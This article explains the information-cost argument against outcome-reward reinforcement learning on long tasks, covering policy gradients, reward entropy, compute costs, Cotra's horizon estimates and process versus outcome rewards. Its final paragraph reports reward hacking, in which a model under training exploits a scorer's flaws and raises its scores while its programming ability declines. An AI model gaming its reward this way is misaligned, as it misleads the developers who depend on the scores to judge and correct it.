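# How much an episode teaches: the information-cost argument against reinforcement learning on long tasks

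## Background: how prediction and reinforcement learning give a model feedback

The information-cost argument concerns the cost of training language models on long tasks. A language model is a neural network with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights, that reads and writes text in units called tokens, each about three quarters of an English word. Developers train it in two main ways. In next-token prediction, the core of pretraining, the model predicts each token of existing text and receives an error signal for each prediction. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, and a score for the attempt determines how the parameters change. If the only score is a pass or fail at the end, the whole attempt yields at most the answer to one yes-or-no question, whether it took a hundred tokens or a million. Some conclude that reinforcement learning will become too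 expensive as tasks grow longer.

The question matters because reinforcement learning now accounts for much of what models can do. The survey *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, 2026) traces this shift through OpenAI's o1, Kimi k1.5 and DeepSeek-R1, which learned through reinforcement learning to write long chains of reasoning before answering.

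### Learning from existing text

Given the beginning of a text, a model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Training reduces the loss, $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually comes next.

Suppose a model is trained on the text "Rain fell overnight", with each word as one token. It gives "Rain" a probability of 1/1024 as the first word, "fell" a probability of 1/8 after "Rain", and "overnight" a probability of 1/32 after "Rain fell". Using base-2 logarithms, the losses are 10, 3 and 5, for a total of 18. The model gets a separate correction at each word, which raises the probability of the right word and lowers that of the rest of the vocabulary. The correction is larger when the model gave the right word a lower probability.

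Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, measured how this loss falls as models, datasets and computing power grow. They averaged the loss over passages of 1,024 tokens, using a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. A model that assigned equal probability to every token in that vocabulary would have a loss of about 15.6 bits per token.

### Learning from the result of an attempt

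An episode, or rollout, is one attempt at a task, from the prompt to the final result. On a mathematics problem, it may be a single stretch of reasoning followed by an answer. On a software task, the model's actions alternate with the computer's responses, as when the model runs a command, reads the output, edits a file and runs the tests.

An outcome reward is a score given once, at the end of an episode. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) defines it as a single deterministic number computed from the final response, and the aim of training is to raise its expected value. A program can often compute this number by comparing the answer with a known correct one or by running unit tests.

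Nobody can differentiate "the tests passed" with respect to a model's parameters, so the method that works for prediction does not carry over directly. Policy-gradient methods differentiate the probability of the episode instead. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook, derives the rule in a few lines. The expected reward is the sum, over all possible episodes $\tau$, of the probability $p(\tau)$ times the reward $R(\tau)$. Because $\nabla p = p\,\nabla \log p$, the gradient of that sum equals the expected value of $R(\tau)\,\nabla \log p(\tau)$, which a developer can estimate from sampled episodes. The logarithm of an episode's probability splits into one term per token the model wrote, plus terms for the environment's replies. Those replies do not depend directly on the parameters, so their terms vanish. For one episode of $T$ tokens this leaves the update

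$$g = A \sum_{t=1}^{T} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t).$$

Here $a_t$ is the token at position $t$, $s_t$ is everything before it, and $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that the model with parameters $\theta$ assigned to $a_t$. The advantage $A$ is the reward minus the expected reward. Subtracting the expected reward reduces the noise in the update without changing its average direction.

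The term $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$ is the same one that next-token prediction uses. With $A = 1$ the update would be a prediction update on the model's own output, and with $A = -1$ it would be the same update with its sign reversed. The reward contributes only the number $A$, which is the same for every token in the episode. If a model makes a mistake at token 300, recovers at token 5,000 and passes at token 10,000, the rule makes the mistake more likely, along with every other step. Working out which earlier steps caused the result is called credit assignment, and the basic rule handles it only by averaging over many episodes.

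A widely used method, proximal policy optimization (PPO), trains a second network, a critic, to predict the eventual reward from each point in the text, so that different tokens can have different advantages. But the critic usually has only final rewards to learn from, and *DeepSeekMath* (2024) argues that this may make it hard to learn accurate predictions at each token. That paper introduced a simpler method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which drops the critic. The model makes several attempts at the same problem (64 in the paper's training run), and each attempt's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

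If a model attempts a problem eight times and passes twice, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Every token in the two successful attempts then gets an advantage of about +1.73, and every token in the six failures gets about −0.58. If all eight attempts fail, or all eight pass, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group, although the group has used its full share of computing time. *Rollout Pass-Rate Control*, a Baidu study by Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), gives the probability that a group of $N$ attempts includes both a pass and a failure as $1 - p^N - (1-p)^N$, where $p$ is the pass rate, the probability that the current model succeeds in one attempt. For groups of eight, this probability is 99 percent at a pass rate of one half and 8 percent at a pass rate of one in a hundred.

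### Bits, entropy and the ceiling on a reward

A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. More generally, an event of probability $p$ carries $-\log_2 p$ bits, so the losses for "Rain fell overnight" were already counts of bits. Entropy is the average number of bits over all the outcomes that might occur. For a pass-or-fail reward it is

$$H(p) = -p \log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p).$$

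The average information in a pass-or-fail result is highest, at one bit, when the pass rate is one half. It falls to 0.81 bits at a pass rate of one quarter, 0.54 at one eighth and 0.08 at one hundredth. At one hundredth, a success provides 6.6 bits, but 99 attempts in a hundred fail, and each failure provides only about 0.014 bits because failure was so likely.

Entropy sets a ceiling on what a reward can teach. Let $S$ stand for whatever the training should convey, such as the correct answer to a problem. To a learner that already has the attempt $\tau$, the reward $r$ gives this much information about $S$:

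$$I(S; r \mid \tau) = H(r \mid \tau) - H(r \mid \tau, S) \le H(r).$$

The first term is the uncertainty about the reward before it arrives, and the second is the uncertainty that would remain for someone who knew $S$. The difference cannot exceed the first term, so a reward cannot convey more bits than its own entropy. Processing the reward afterwards cannot add information to it. A policy-gradient update may change billions of parameters, but the gradient of each token's log-probability depends only on the model and its own attempt, and the reward multiplies that gradient.

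A finer score raises this bound, to about 3.5 bits for eleven equally likely levels. The bound applies only to the reward. Error messages and other text that a model reads during an episode may contain far more information, but the basic rule trains only on the tokens that the model wrote.

### What a token costs

Kaplan and colleagues estimate that running a model of $N$ parameters on one token, called a forward pass, takes about $2N$ arithmetic operations, one multiplication and one addition per parameter. Training adds a backward pass, which works out how each parameter affected the loss. *CWM* (2025), a paper on a code-generation model, explains that the backward pass takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass because it needs gradients for both the weights and the inputs of each layer. Training on an existing token therefore takes about $6N$ operations. In reinforcement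 learning, the model must first generate the token, which brings the total to about $8N$.

These figures leave out attention, through which each token draws on earlier ones. The computation it needs per token rises with the length of the text. In *CWM*'s derivation, training a network of $L$ layers and width $d$ on a text of $S$ tokens takes a further $6SdL$ operations per token. Kaplan and colleagues could ignore that term at 1,024 tokens. But under their approximation $N \approx 12Ld^2$, the attention term equals the other $6N$ operations once $S$ reaches $12d$, or 96,000 tokens for a network 8,000 units wide. Long episodes can therefore take more computation per token than short ones, at least with ordinary attention.

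Operation counts also understate how much chip time it takes to generate text. When a model trains on existing text, all the tokens are available from the start, so a chip can load a block of parameters from memory once and apply it to thousands of tokens together. When a model generates text, each token depends on the one before it, so the chip has to read the parameters from memory again for every token. A 16-bit parameter occupies two bytes and is used in two operations per step, or about one operation per byte. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) compares this with the 156 operations per byte that Nvidia's A100 chip needs to run at full speed. JAX's *All About Rooflines* puts the threshold for Google's TPU v5e at about 240. Below these thresholds, the chip's arithmetic units sit idle while data arrives.

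Generating many attempts in parallel speeds up generation because each reading of the parameters serves all of them. In *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) quadrupled the batch on fixed hardware at Tencent and raised generation speed by a factor of 2.29. *SortedRL* (2026) notes one limit on the gain, which is that each attempt has its own cache of intermediate results that the chip must keep reloading. The gain is also limited because attempts end at different times. *EfficientRollout* (2026) describes how short responses finish first and the batch shrinks, leaving a few long responses to hold up the whole step while most of the computing capacity goes unused.

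Generation accounts for a quarter of the operations, $2N$ out of $8N$, but takes a much larger share of the time. Gholipour and colleagues cite measurements in which it took from roughly 70 to over 90 percent of the time in a training step, in systems where the update waits for every attempt to finish. In their own tests, with shorter responses, it took 49 percent, rising to 58 percent when the model wrote longer chains of reasoning.

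### Four ways to measure a long task

Researchers call the length of a task its horizon, and they measure it in several units. Steps count the rounds of action and reply between the model and its environment. Tokens count the text the model writes over the whole episode. Machine hours count the time the episode takes to run, including waiting for tools. A command that starts a two-hour simulation takes one step and perhaps thirty tokens, but two machine hours. Developers have to watch all three. The training recipe that Zhu and colleagues use, for example, filters out attempts that exceed a limit on context length, time or number of steps.

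Human hours measure the length of a task by the time a skilled person would need to do it. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, uses this unit to track how long a task models can complete. There is no fixed rate for converting human hours into the tokens a model uses in an attempt. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), the fullest statement of the information-cost argument, reports that OpenAI's o3 succeeded half the time on tasks that take people about an hour and a half, with an allowance of about 16 million input and output tokens per task. The essay also gives a figure of one million output tokens for such a task, which it states is a guess. Tokens are the relevant unit for the argument because they determine the compute.

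### The argument

The comparison at the root of the argument also appears in Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret*, a study of low-cost fine-tuning by an AI company. There, supervised learning supplies a number of bits proportional to the tokens in an episode, while a policy gradient supplies a roughly constant number, however long the episode is. Set out in full, the argument has three premises:

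1. Next-token prediction gives feedback on every token, so the information on offer grows in proportion to the text.
2. An outcome reward conveys at most its own entropy, which for pass or fail is no more than one bit per episode, whatever the episode's length.
3. The compute an episode uses grows at least in proportion to its tokens, and longer tasks take more tokens.

If a model's average loss on existing text is $h$ bits per token, prediction provides up to $h/6N$ bits per operation. Reinforcement learning on episodes of $T$ tokens provides at most $H(p)/8NT$. The first figure is larger by a factor of $4hT/3H(p)$, which grows in proportion to $T$, before accounting for attention or the slowness of generation. The conclusion is that the longer the task, the less a model can learn per unit of compute, until training on long tasks with outcome rewards takes too much compute to be worth doing.

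## 2016 to 2023: task length as a multiplier on training cost

The comparison of bits is older than large language models. Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Facebook, made it famous at the NIPS machine-learning conference in 2016. According to Synced's *Yann LeCun Cake Analogy 2.0* (2019), he compared intelligence to a cake, with unsupervised learning as the bulk of it, supervised learning as the icing and reinforcement learning as the cherry.

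The following January, LeCun (2017) added numbers to the cake analogy in his slides *A Path to AI*. He credited reinforcement learning with "a few bits for some samples". For supervised learning, in which people supply the right answer for each input, he gave 10 to 10,000 bits per sample, and for unsupervised learning he gave millions. By unsupervised learning he meant predicting one part of the input from another, such as the next frames of a video. In later slides, LeCun (2019) called this self-supervised learning, a term that also covers next-token prediction.

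LeCun cared about bits because he wanted to train large networks, and he thought that the more information a network must predict for each sample, the larger it can be. He quoted Geoffrey Hinton's estimate that the brain has about $10^{14}$ synapses and a life lasts about $10^9$ seconds. Setting every synapse by experience would take some $10^5$ constraints per second, and Hinton thought only perception could supply that many. The argument applies to a network that starts with nothing, so we can't use it to estimate how many bits a network needs once prediction has set most of its parameters.

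LeCun also warned on the slide that the bits from prediction are unreliable. A network that naively predicts video averages the plausible futures and produces a blur. He added that the cake analogy was not a criticism of reinforcement learning, which his laboratory used.

LeCun's cake analogy does not account for the length of a task. He counted bits per sample, and a sample might be one move or an entire game. Task length entered the argument four years later, in a forecast of when AI would transform the economy.

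### The effective horizon length

According to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, the foundation Open Philanthropy asked its researcher Ajeya Cotra in 2020 to work out when human-level AI would arrive. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, estimated how much computation it would take, with the methods of 2020, to train a model able to speed up world economic growth about tenfold. Her main estimates took the size of that model from the computing power of the human brain. The formula was

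$$C = F \times H_{\text{eff}} \times K P^{\alpha}.$$

Here $C$ is the number of arithmetic operations in the training run. $F$ is the number of operations the model performs per subjective second, the time the model takes to process as much material as a person does in one second (three or four words, for a reader). $P$ is the number of parameters, and $K P^{\alpha}$ is the number of data points the model needs. Cotra put $\alpha$ at about 0.8 and $K$ at about 1,700.

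The remaining term, $H_{\text{eff}}$, is the effective horizon length. It is the amount of experience, in subjective seconds, that the model must process on average before it is possible to tell whether a small change has made it better or worse. This is about one token for next-token prediction, but it may be a whole game for a game scored only at the end, or several games if luck plays a large part.

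The number of data points in the formula does not depend on the horizon, so if feedback takes twice as long to arrive, the whole run takes twice as much compute. The information-cost argument leads to the same conclusion about episodes. Cotra reached it by extrapolating from how much data existing models needed and multiplying by the horizon length, rather than by counting bits.

Her worked example was a model that could learn an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person. People need hours of play to get good at a new game, so she set the horizon at one subjective hour, or 3,600 seconds. She guessed that the model would need about 3 billion parameters and $10^{11}$ operations per subjective second, which puts it somewhere between a bee and a mouse. The number of data points is then $1{,}700 \times (3 \times 10^9)^{0.8}$, or about 65 billion, and the total is

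$$10^{11} \times 3{,}600 \times 6.5 \times 10^{10} \approx 2 \times 10^{25}$$

operations. (The report prints $10^{11}$ where the parameter count belongs, but its total fits 3 billion.) At $10^{17}$ operations per dollar, that comes to about $200 million. With a horizon of one second, the same model would cost about $65,000. With a horizon of a year, it would cost about $2 trillion.

Cotra's forecast used three settings, each covering a 1,000-fold range of horizon lengths. The percentages are the probabilities she assigned to them. She assigned the remaining probability to other ways of estimating the total and to the possibility that every estimate was too low.

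| Setting | Range of horizons | Median horizon | Median training compute | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 1 second to 17 minutes | 32 seconds | $10^{31}$ operations | 20% |
| Medium | 17 minutes to 12 days | 9 hours | $3 \times 10^{34}$ | 30% |
| Long | 12 days to 32 years | 1 year | $10^{38}$ | 15% |

The choice of horizon moved the median by a factor of ten million. Cotra called it her biggest source of uncertainty.

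Cotra's case for a long horizon began with how slowly neural networks learn. DeepMind's AlphaStar played the equivalent of 400,000 years of StarCraft, while professional players train for a few years. Cotra thought that a transformative model would have to learn new skills about as efficiently as a person does. She also thought researchers were unlikely to design such a learning method by hand, so it would have to emerge from training, as it had from evolution. But telling which of two similar models learns better may require watching both of them learn, and in evolution, each such comparison took roughly a generation. That suggested a horizon of months or years.

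She also gave reasons why the horizon might be much shorter. People can reward a step they expect to help later, as parents approve when children do their homework. A model might learn short steps of reasoning and chain them together, or learn a method on small problems that also works on large ones, as the rules of arithmetic do. Long-range behaviour may also be simple enough to learn from few examples. OpenAI's bot for the video game Dota 2 beat people in games of about 20 minutes with a horizon of about two minutes, largely because its fast combat tactics made up for mediocre strategy.

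Most tasks need skills with several different horizons, so the average horizon depends heavily on the mixture. Cotra illustrated this with horizons running from one second to a billion seconds in tenfold steps. A share $q$ of the data goes to the shortest horizon, the same share of what is left goes to the next, and so on. The average horizon is 15 minutes with $q = 0.8$ and 4.4 years with $q = 0.2$. Even in the 15-minute case, only one data point in two million has the longest horizon, but those points account for more than half of the average. A few very long episodes can therefore take more compute than all the rest of training.

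The human genome holds about 750 million bytes, and whatever evolution selected for over our ancestors' whole lifetimes had to fit in it. Another of Cotra's estimates assumes that long episodes only need to set that many parameters, which lowers the median from $10^{38}$ to about $3 \times 10^{33}$ operations. She gave this estimate a probability of 10 percent. She doubted it because it implied that a model able to pick up a new video game within an hour or so should have cost only about $2 million to train, and nobody had built one.

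### An experiment with an adjustable horizon

Cotra had assumed that training compute rises in proportion to the horizon. Hilton, Tang and Schulman (2023) tested part of that assumption at OpenAI in *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning*. They used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, to build a task whose horizon they could change while keeping everything else the same.

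At each timestep, the network receives a random digit, labels it, and immediately gets a reward of 1 if the label is right or 0 if it is wrong. The next digit doesn't depend on the previous one or on the network's answer. The task never ends, so success is measured by the share of digits the network labels correctly.

The horizon lies entirely in the learning rule. For each label, the rule adds up the reward for that digit and all the rewards that follow, shrinking them by a factor $\gamma$, the discount rate, for every timestep of delay. Hilton and his co-authors set

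$$\gamma = 1 - \frac{2}{h+1}$$

and varied the horizon $h$ from 1 to 256 timesteps. (In this section $h$ is a number of timesteps, not a loss per token.) At $h = 1$ the discount rate is zero, and each label gets credit only for its own digit. At $h = 256$ the rate is about 0.992, and the credit for labelling a seven includes the rewards for hundreds of later digits, which the label did nothing to bring about.

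Since those later rewards have nothing to do with the label, they are pure noise, and the amount of noise follows from the discount rate. A reward $k$ timesteps later enters the sum with weight $\gamma^k$ and adds $\gamma^{2k}$ times the variance of a single reward. The total is

$$(\gamma^2 + \gamma^4 + \gamma^6 + \dots)\,\mathrm{Var}(r) = \frac{\gamma^2}{1-\gamma^2}\,\mathrm{Var}(r) = \frac{1}{4}\left(h + \frac{1}{h} - 2\right)\mathrm{Var}(r).$$

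This is zero at $h = 1$, about 31 times the variance of one reward at $h = 128$, and about 63 times at $h = 256$. A critic can learn to subtract the average of the noise, but not the variation around it. The covariance matrix of the policy gradient, which measures how much the update varies from one batch to the next, is then approximately

$$\Sigma_\theta + \Pi_\theta\left(h + \frac{1}{h} - 2\right).$$

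The first matrix, $\Sigma_\theta$, is the noise that would remain with perfect credit assignment. The second, $\Pi_\theta$, sets the scale of the noise from crediting labels with rewards they did not cause. Neither depends on $h$. Once $h$ is more than a few timesteps, the $1/h$ term hardly matters, so the noise is roughly a fixed part plus a part proportional to the horizon.

Doubling the batch size halves the variance of the average update, so a developer can offset a rise in variance by collecting proportionally more data. The number of digits a network needs to reach a given accuracy should therefore follow the same pattern as the variance, a constant plus a multiple of $h$.

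To test this, Hilton and colleagues counted the timesteps that networks of different sizes needed to reach 99 percent accuracy. For each size, the count was close to linear in $h$, though the fit was worse for short horizons and large networks. At the shortest horizons, the count fell as $h$ rose, and they suspected their training settings caused this.

For a network of about a million parameters, the fitted curves imply that an efficient training run takes about five times as much compute at a horizon of 256 as at a horizon of 1. Under Cotra's formula, which makes compute proportional to the horizon, it would take 256 times as much. Most of what the network had to learn was how to recognise digits, and the compute needed for that did not depend on the horizon.

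They also asked whether the penalty for a long horizon grows with model size. The best model size for a compute budget $C$ followed a power law, $N = aC^b$. If a longer horizon only lowered the coefficient $a$, models of every size would need the same multiple of compute. If it changed the exponent $b$, the multiple would depend on model size. They found that the horizon mostly changed the coefficient. The fitted exponent did fall, from 0.80 at $h = 1$ to 0.66 at $h = 256$, but they attributed at least some of the fall to a measurement problem, because the larger networks had not trained for long enough at long horizons. The evidence for a constant exponent is therefore weaker than the evidence for the straight lines.

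Differences between tasks were much larger than any the adjustable horizon produced. Hilton's team also trained networks on a one-against-one version of Dota 2 and on three simpler video games. The exponent for Dota 2 was 0.76, close to that for MNIST at $h = 1$, but a network of the same size had to train about 2,000 times longer on Dota 2 to use compute efficiently. Earlier work on prediction had found a factor of only about 20 between small images and text. The MNIST result makes a longer horizon a plausible cause of the gap, since a good move in Dota 2 may not help until minutes later. The experiment does not show how much of the factor of 2,000 comes from the horizon, because Dota 2 also differs from labelling digits in nearly every other way.

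The paper acknowledges several limits of the digit task. Its timesteps are independent, whereas in most tasks an early mistake changes everything that follows. This independence keeps the growth of the noise linear, while later theorems describe tasks in which the signal about an early step shrinks exponentially. The network also never has to explore, because every digit brings a reward that shows whether the label was right. The most important limit for the information-cost argument is that the rewards are not sparse. With a reward at every timestep, the network receives as much feedback per operation at $h = 256$ as at $h = 1$, and only credit assignment gets worse. An outcome reward on a long episode provides less feedback per operation and also makes credit assignment harder.

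For a forecast like Cotra's, the fixed part means that long horizons require less training than she assumed. But her effective horizon was meant to cover sparse and noisy rewards as well as delay, and the experiment measured only delay. Including the other factors could raise the requirement again, possibly past her estimate. Hilton and colleagues also noted that the part proportional to the horizon dominates only when the fixed part has become negligible, and they did not know whether that happens in any realistic task.

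Language models also differ from these networks in that they start reinforcement learning already trained. The team roughly estimated that a person would need between a hundredth and a thousandth as much Dota 2 as their networks to reach the same level, and expected the gap to be smaller for pretrained models. In their formula, pretraining may already have covered much of the fixed part, as it would for a network that could recognise digits before the experiment began. The total would then be lower, but the horizon would account for a larger share of it.

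### The multiplier in retrospect

Cotra soon moved towards shorter horizons. In 2020 her median date for transformative AI was about 2050, and two years later it was about 2040. *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (Cotra, 2022) gives the prospect of training on short horizons as one of the main reasons, along with a lower bar for what counts as transformative and surprisingly fast progress. It also describes a revision that pointed towards later dates. Research on the language model Chinchilla had found that the data a model needs grows in proportion to its parameters, not to their 0.8th power as she had assumed. In her formula each additional data point adds a full horizon of computation, so a steeper data requirement increases the computation needed to train on long horizons.

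By 2026 even 2040 looked late to many forecasters. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* attributes the error mainly to underestimating algorithmic progress. Cotra had expected better methods to make training about 30 percent more efficient each year, based mostly on one paper about image classifiers. The actual figure was about 200 percent. Combined with the growth in computing power, effective compute grew about 10.7-fold a year, rather than the 3.6-fold that such forecasts had assumed.

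The review gives the horizon a minor role because dropping every estimate except a brain-sized model with a horizon of hours to days barely changes the forecast. The higher and lower estimates had roughly cancelled out. That result depends on Cotra's weights, though, and someone who had been sure of the short or the long horizon would have got a very different date. The two settings differ by a factor of ten million, which takes more than twelve years to cover at a steady 3.6-fold growth per year and about seven at 10.7-fold. Fast progress in algorithms made the horizon matter less for the date, but it did not reduce the compute needed for long-horizon training relative to short-horizon training.

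Nobody has measured the horizon that a transformative model would need. The research group Epoch AI criticised the 2020 report for having so many free variables that its range of compute requirements was very broad. A review on Astral Codex Ten tries to narrow the range using METR's measurements of the length of tasks that models can complete. It rules out a horizon of seconds because models could already do most tasks that take people seconds, and many that take an hour. It also suggests that AI will need a horizon of weeks or months before it can seriously speed up its own development.

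But METR measures a task by the hours it takes a human, while the effective horizon in Cotra's formula is the amount of experience that training must process to get one useful piece of feedback. A model might learn to work for hours from feedback on much shorter pieces of work, which is what Cotra had in mind when she listed reasons for a shorter horizon. Models have since completed much longer tasks, and Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* puts the length of easily checked software tasks they can complete at around 20 times what METR's tasks show. This growth would be evidence for a long training horizon only if the models had needed feedback on whole tasks of that length to learn them.

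## 2022 to January 2025: step-by-step grading loses ground to outcome reward

The information-cost argument assumes that a model gets a single score at the end of each attempt. Developers can also use a process reward, which scores the intermediate steps, and most comparisons published between 2022 and 2024 favoured it. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek showed that a model could learn to reason at length from little more than whether its final answers were right.

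### Human labels for each step

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind published the first thorough comparison of step-by-step grading and outcome reward on a language task in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022). They trained a 70-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems. Annotators read 1,560 of the model's solutions and marked the first major mistake in each, meaning a step that was false or that the model would have to undo to reach the right answer. Steps before the mistake counted as correct and the rest as incorrect, which gave 9,856 step labels. The team used these labels to train a process reward model, which estimates whether the steps so far are correct. They also trained an outcome reward model, which learned only from whether each solution ended in the right answer.

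Both networks then guided a simple form of reinforcement learning. With the step scorer, the model wrote 96 candidates for each next step, kept the best one and continued from there. With the outcome scorer, it wrote 96 whole solutions and kept the best. It then trained on the solutions it had kept. When the trained models chose among 96 solutions to each test problem, the one with step scores got 12.9 percent of the answers wrong and the one with outcome scores got 12.7 percent wrong.

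The type of feedback seemed to matter more for whether right answers rested on sound reasoning, but training on human-written solutions may explain most of the difference. When a model learned from final answers alone, with only five worked examples in its prompt, 12.4 percent of its right answers contained a faulty step. The figure was 3.8 percent for the model with step scores, which had first trained on human-written solutions. Another model that first trained on those solutions reached 3.7 percent, even though its reinforcement learning used only final answers.

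Uesato and colleagues also found, to their surprise, that the outcome reward model's predictions agreed better with the human step labels than with the outcome labels it was trained on. The model trained on 96 attempts at each of about 7,100 problems. Across that many attempts, faulty steps tend to appear in solutions that fail, and a network can learn this pattern. Outcome labels can therefore teach a network something about individual steps, at least on simple arithmetic, where a mistake usually makes the final answer wrong.

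*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI, 2023) used far more labels and harder problems, taken from MATH, a collection of competition mathematics. A version of GPT-4 wrote solutions with one step per line, and human labellers marked each step as positive, negative or neutral, stopping at the first negative one. Neutral was for ambiguous steps, such as a valid step that was a poor idea. The training set contained about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. Most were wrong solutions that the current scorer had rated highly, because these showed where the scorer was mistaken.

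Stopping at the first mistake limits how much information the labels can carry. If we ignore neutral labels, a solution of $K$ steps has $K+1$ possible results, because the first mistake can come at any step or there can be none. The labels carry at most $\log_2(K+1)$ bits, or about 3.5 bits for ten steps, compared with at most one bit for a right-or-wrong grade. But doubling the number of steps raises the labels' maximum by only about one bit, so the maximum information per step also falls as solutions get longer.

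Lightman and colleagues tested each scorer by having it pick one solution from many and checking whether the pick had the right answer. To control the comparison, they trained small scorers on identical sets of solutions, using a large scorer in place of human labellers. Scorers trained on step labels beat those trained on outcome labels at every training set size when picking from 500 solutions per problem. At full scale, the process reward model chose a correct answer for 78.2 percent of 500 held-out MATH problems, picking from up to 1,860 solutions per problem. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, with 100 solutions per question, it got 72.9 percent right, compared with 63.8 percent for the outcome reward model and 61.3 percent for a majority vote among the solutions.

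"Let's Verify Step by Step" attributed DeepMind's near-tie to scale, because in its own data a small number of step labels did about as well as a large number of outcome labels. But its experiments tested how well a scorer chose among finished solutions, and deliberately left out reinforcement learning, so the model that wrote the solutions never changed. Reinforcement learning is a harder test of a scorer, because the model shifts towards whatever gets a high score, including text unlike anything in the scorer's training data.

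### Step labels from repeated completion

Human labels are expensive, especially for mathematics that few people can check. In *Math-Shepherd*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) labelled steps automatically instead. Their method takes a solution up to a certain step, has a model finish it eight times, and counts the step as good if any of the eight final answers is right. They labelled about 440,000 solutions this way and trained a process reward model on them.

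The labels are noisy. With four completions per step, they matched human judgments on 86 percent of the 160 steps the team checked. More completions made them less accurate, because a faulty step then has more chances to reach the right answer by luck.

The amount of extra text grows faster than the solution's length. A ten-step solution has nine intermediate points, with nine steps left after the first and one left after the last. If each completion takes as many steps as the original had left, completing the solution once from every point takes 45 steps, and doing so eight times takes 360. In general, $n$ completions from each point of a $K$-step solution take about $nK^2/2$ steps, so doubling the solution's length roughly quadruples the steps needed to label it. Wang and colleagues acknowledged that their method needs a lot of computing power, though it still cost much less than human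 labelling.

The information-cost argument therefore still applies to labelling by completion, because each completion is itself an episode with a pass-or-fail result. The method produces $K$ labels for about $nK^2/2$ steps of text, so the number of labels per unit of compute is still inversely proportional to the length of the solution. The method does improve credit assignment, because the completions show where in a solution the chance of success rose or fell.

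That benefit was modest. Training with the step scores raised the accuracy of Mistral-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, from 28.6 to 33.0 percent on MATH, while training with outcome scores raised it to 31.3 percent. The step scorer also lost its advantage over majority voting after the reinforcement learning. Before the training, using the scorer to pick from 256 solutions to each MATH problem gave 37.3 percent accuracy, compared with 35.1 percent for a majority vote. Afterwards, the scorer gave 41.1 percent and the vote gave 42.3 percent. The researchers thought that the original scorer was no longer good enough for the improved model.

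A scorer can't go out of date if there isn't one. Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *VinePPO*, had the current model finish each training attempt nine times from every intermediate point. The share of completions that succeed is an estimate $\hat V$ of the chance of success from that point, and the advantage of a step is the change it makes:

$$\hat A_k = \hat V(\text{after step } k) - \hat V(\text{before step } k).$$

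Every token in the step gets this advantage. In one example, the model writes an eight-step solution to find the vertex of a parabola. The two steps that complete the square get advantages of 0.2 and 0.5, and the other six get zero. A basic policy gradient would have rewarded all eight equally.

PPO's critic is meant to supply such estimates without the extra completions. But when the team had a critic choose the best of five possible next steps, it did little better than chance for most of training.

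The completions lengthened the average training step from 312 to 583 seconds for a 7-billion-parameter model, and from 80 to 380 seconds for a 1.1-billion-parameter model. Because the models learned more from each step, VinePPO still matched PPO's best accuracy in about two thirds of PPO's time with the larger model and a third with the smaller one. VinePPO also beat GRPO when both methods had the same number of training attempts, not counting the extra completions.

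These solutions were at most 1,024 tokens long, and the computation needed for the completions grows with the square of the number of steps. The method also requires restarting an attempt from any intermediate point. That is easy when the attempt consists only of text, but on a software task the developer would also have to restore the computer's files and running programs.

### DeepSeek-R1 trains on final answers

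DeepSeek's researchers knew the case for step scores well, since two core contributors to the company's reasoning model, Peiyi Wang and Zhihong Shao, had worked on *Math-Shepherd*. But in *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) did not score reasoning steps. To make their first model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, they used GRPO to train a pretrained model with 671 billion parameters, 37 billion of which are active for each token. Fixed rules computed the reward. On a mathematics problem, a program compared the final answer with the known one, and on a programming problem it ran tests. The only other reward was for putting the reasoning and the answer in the required format.

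The model trained for 10,400 steps, each with 16 attempts at each of 32 questions, for a total of about 5.3 million attempts. During training, its accuracy rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent on the 2024 AIME, a high-school mathematics competition, and from about 55 to 90 percent on the hardest level of MATH problems. The run took 101,000 hours of GPU time, which would cost about $202,000 to rent, or just under four cents per attempt.

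The answers grew longer throughout training, although the reward did not depend on length. Words that suggest the model is reconsidering, such as "wait" and "mistake", became five to seven times as common. At step 8,200 the team raised the limit on an answer from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, and both length and accuracy jumped. The final DeepSeek-R1, which went through several more stages of training, averaged 8,793 tokens of reasoning on competition problems from 2024. GPT-4o, a model without this kind of training, wrote 711 on the same problems. As answers grew, each bit of reward required more compute, yet the model kept improving.

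Pretraining had made this possible. Guo and colleagues noted that the pretraining data contained a lot of mathematics and code, so the model could already write plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to select from. GRPO learns from a question only if the group of attempts includes both a pass and a failure. At a pass rate of 15.6 percent, a group of 16 attempts has a 93 percent chance of including both.

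The researchers gave two reasons for avoiding neural reward models on reasoning tasks, whether those models scored steps or outcomes. First, during large-scale reinforcement learning, the model being trained learns to exploit the scorer's flaws, which is called reward hacking. Second, retraining the scorer takes a lot of compute and complicates training. In the example they documented, scores from a helpfulness scorer rose while the model got worse at programming contests. This is only indirect evidence about step scorers, though the step scorer in *Math-Shepherd* also became unreliable, after much less training.

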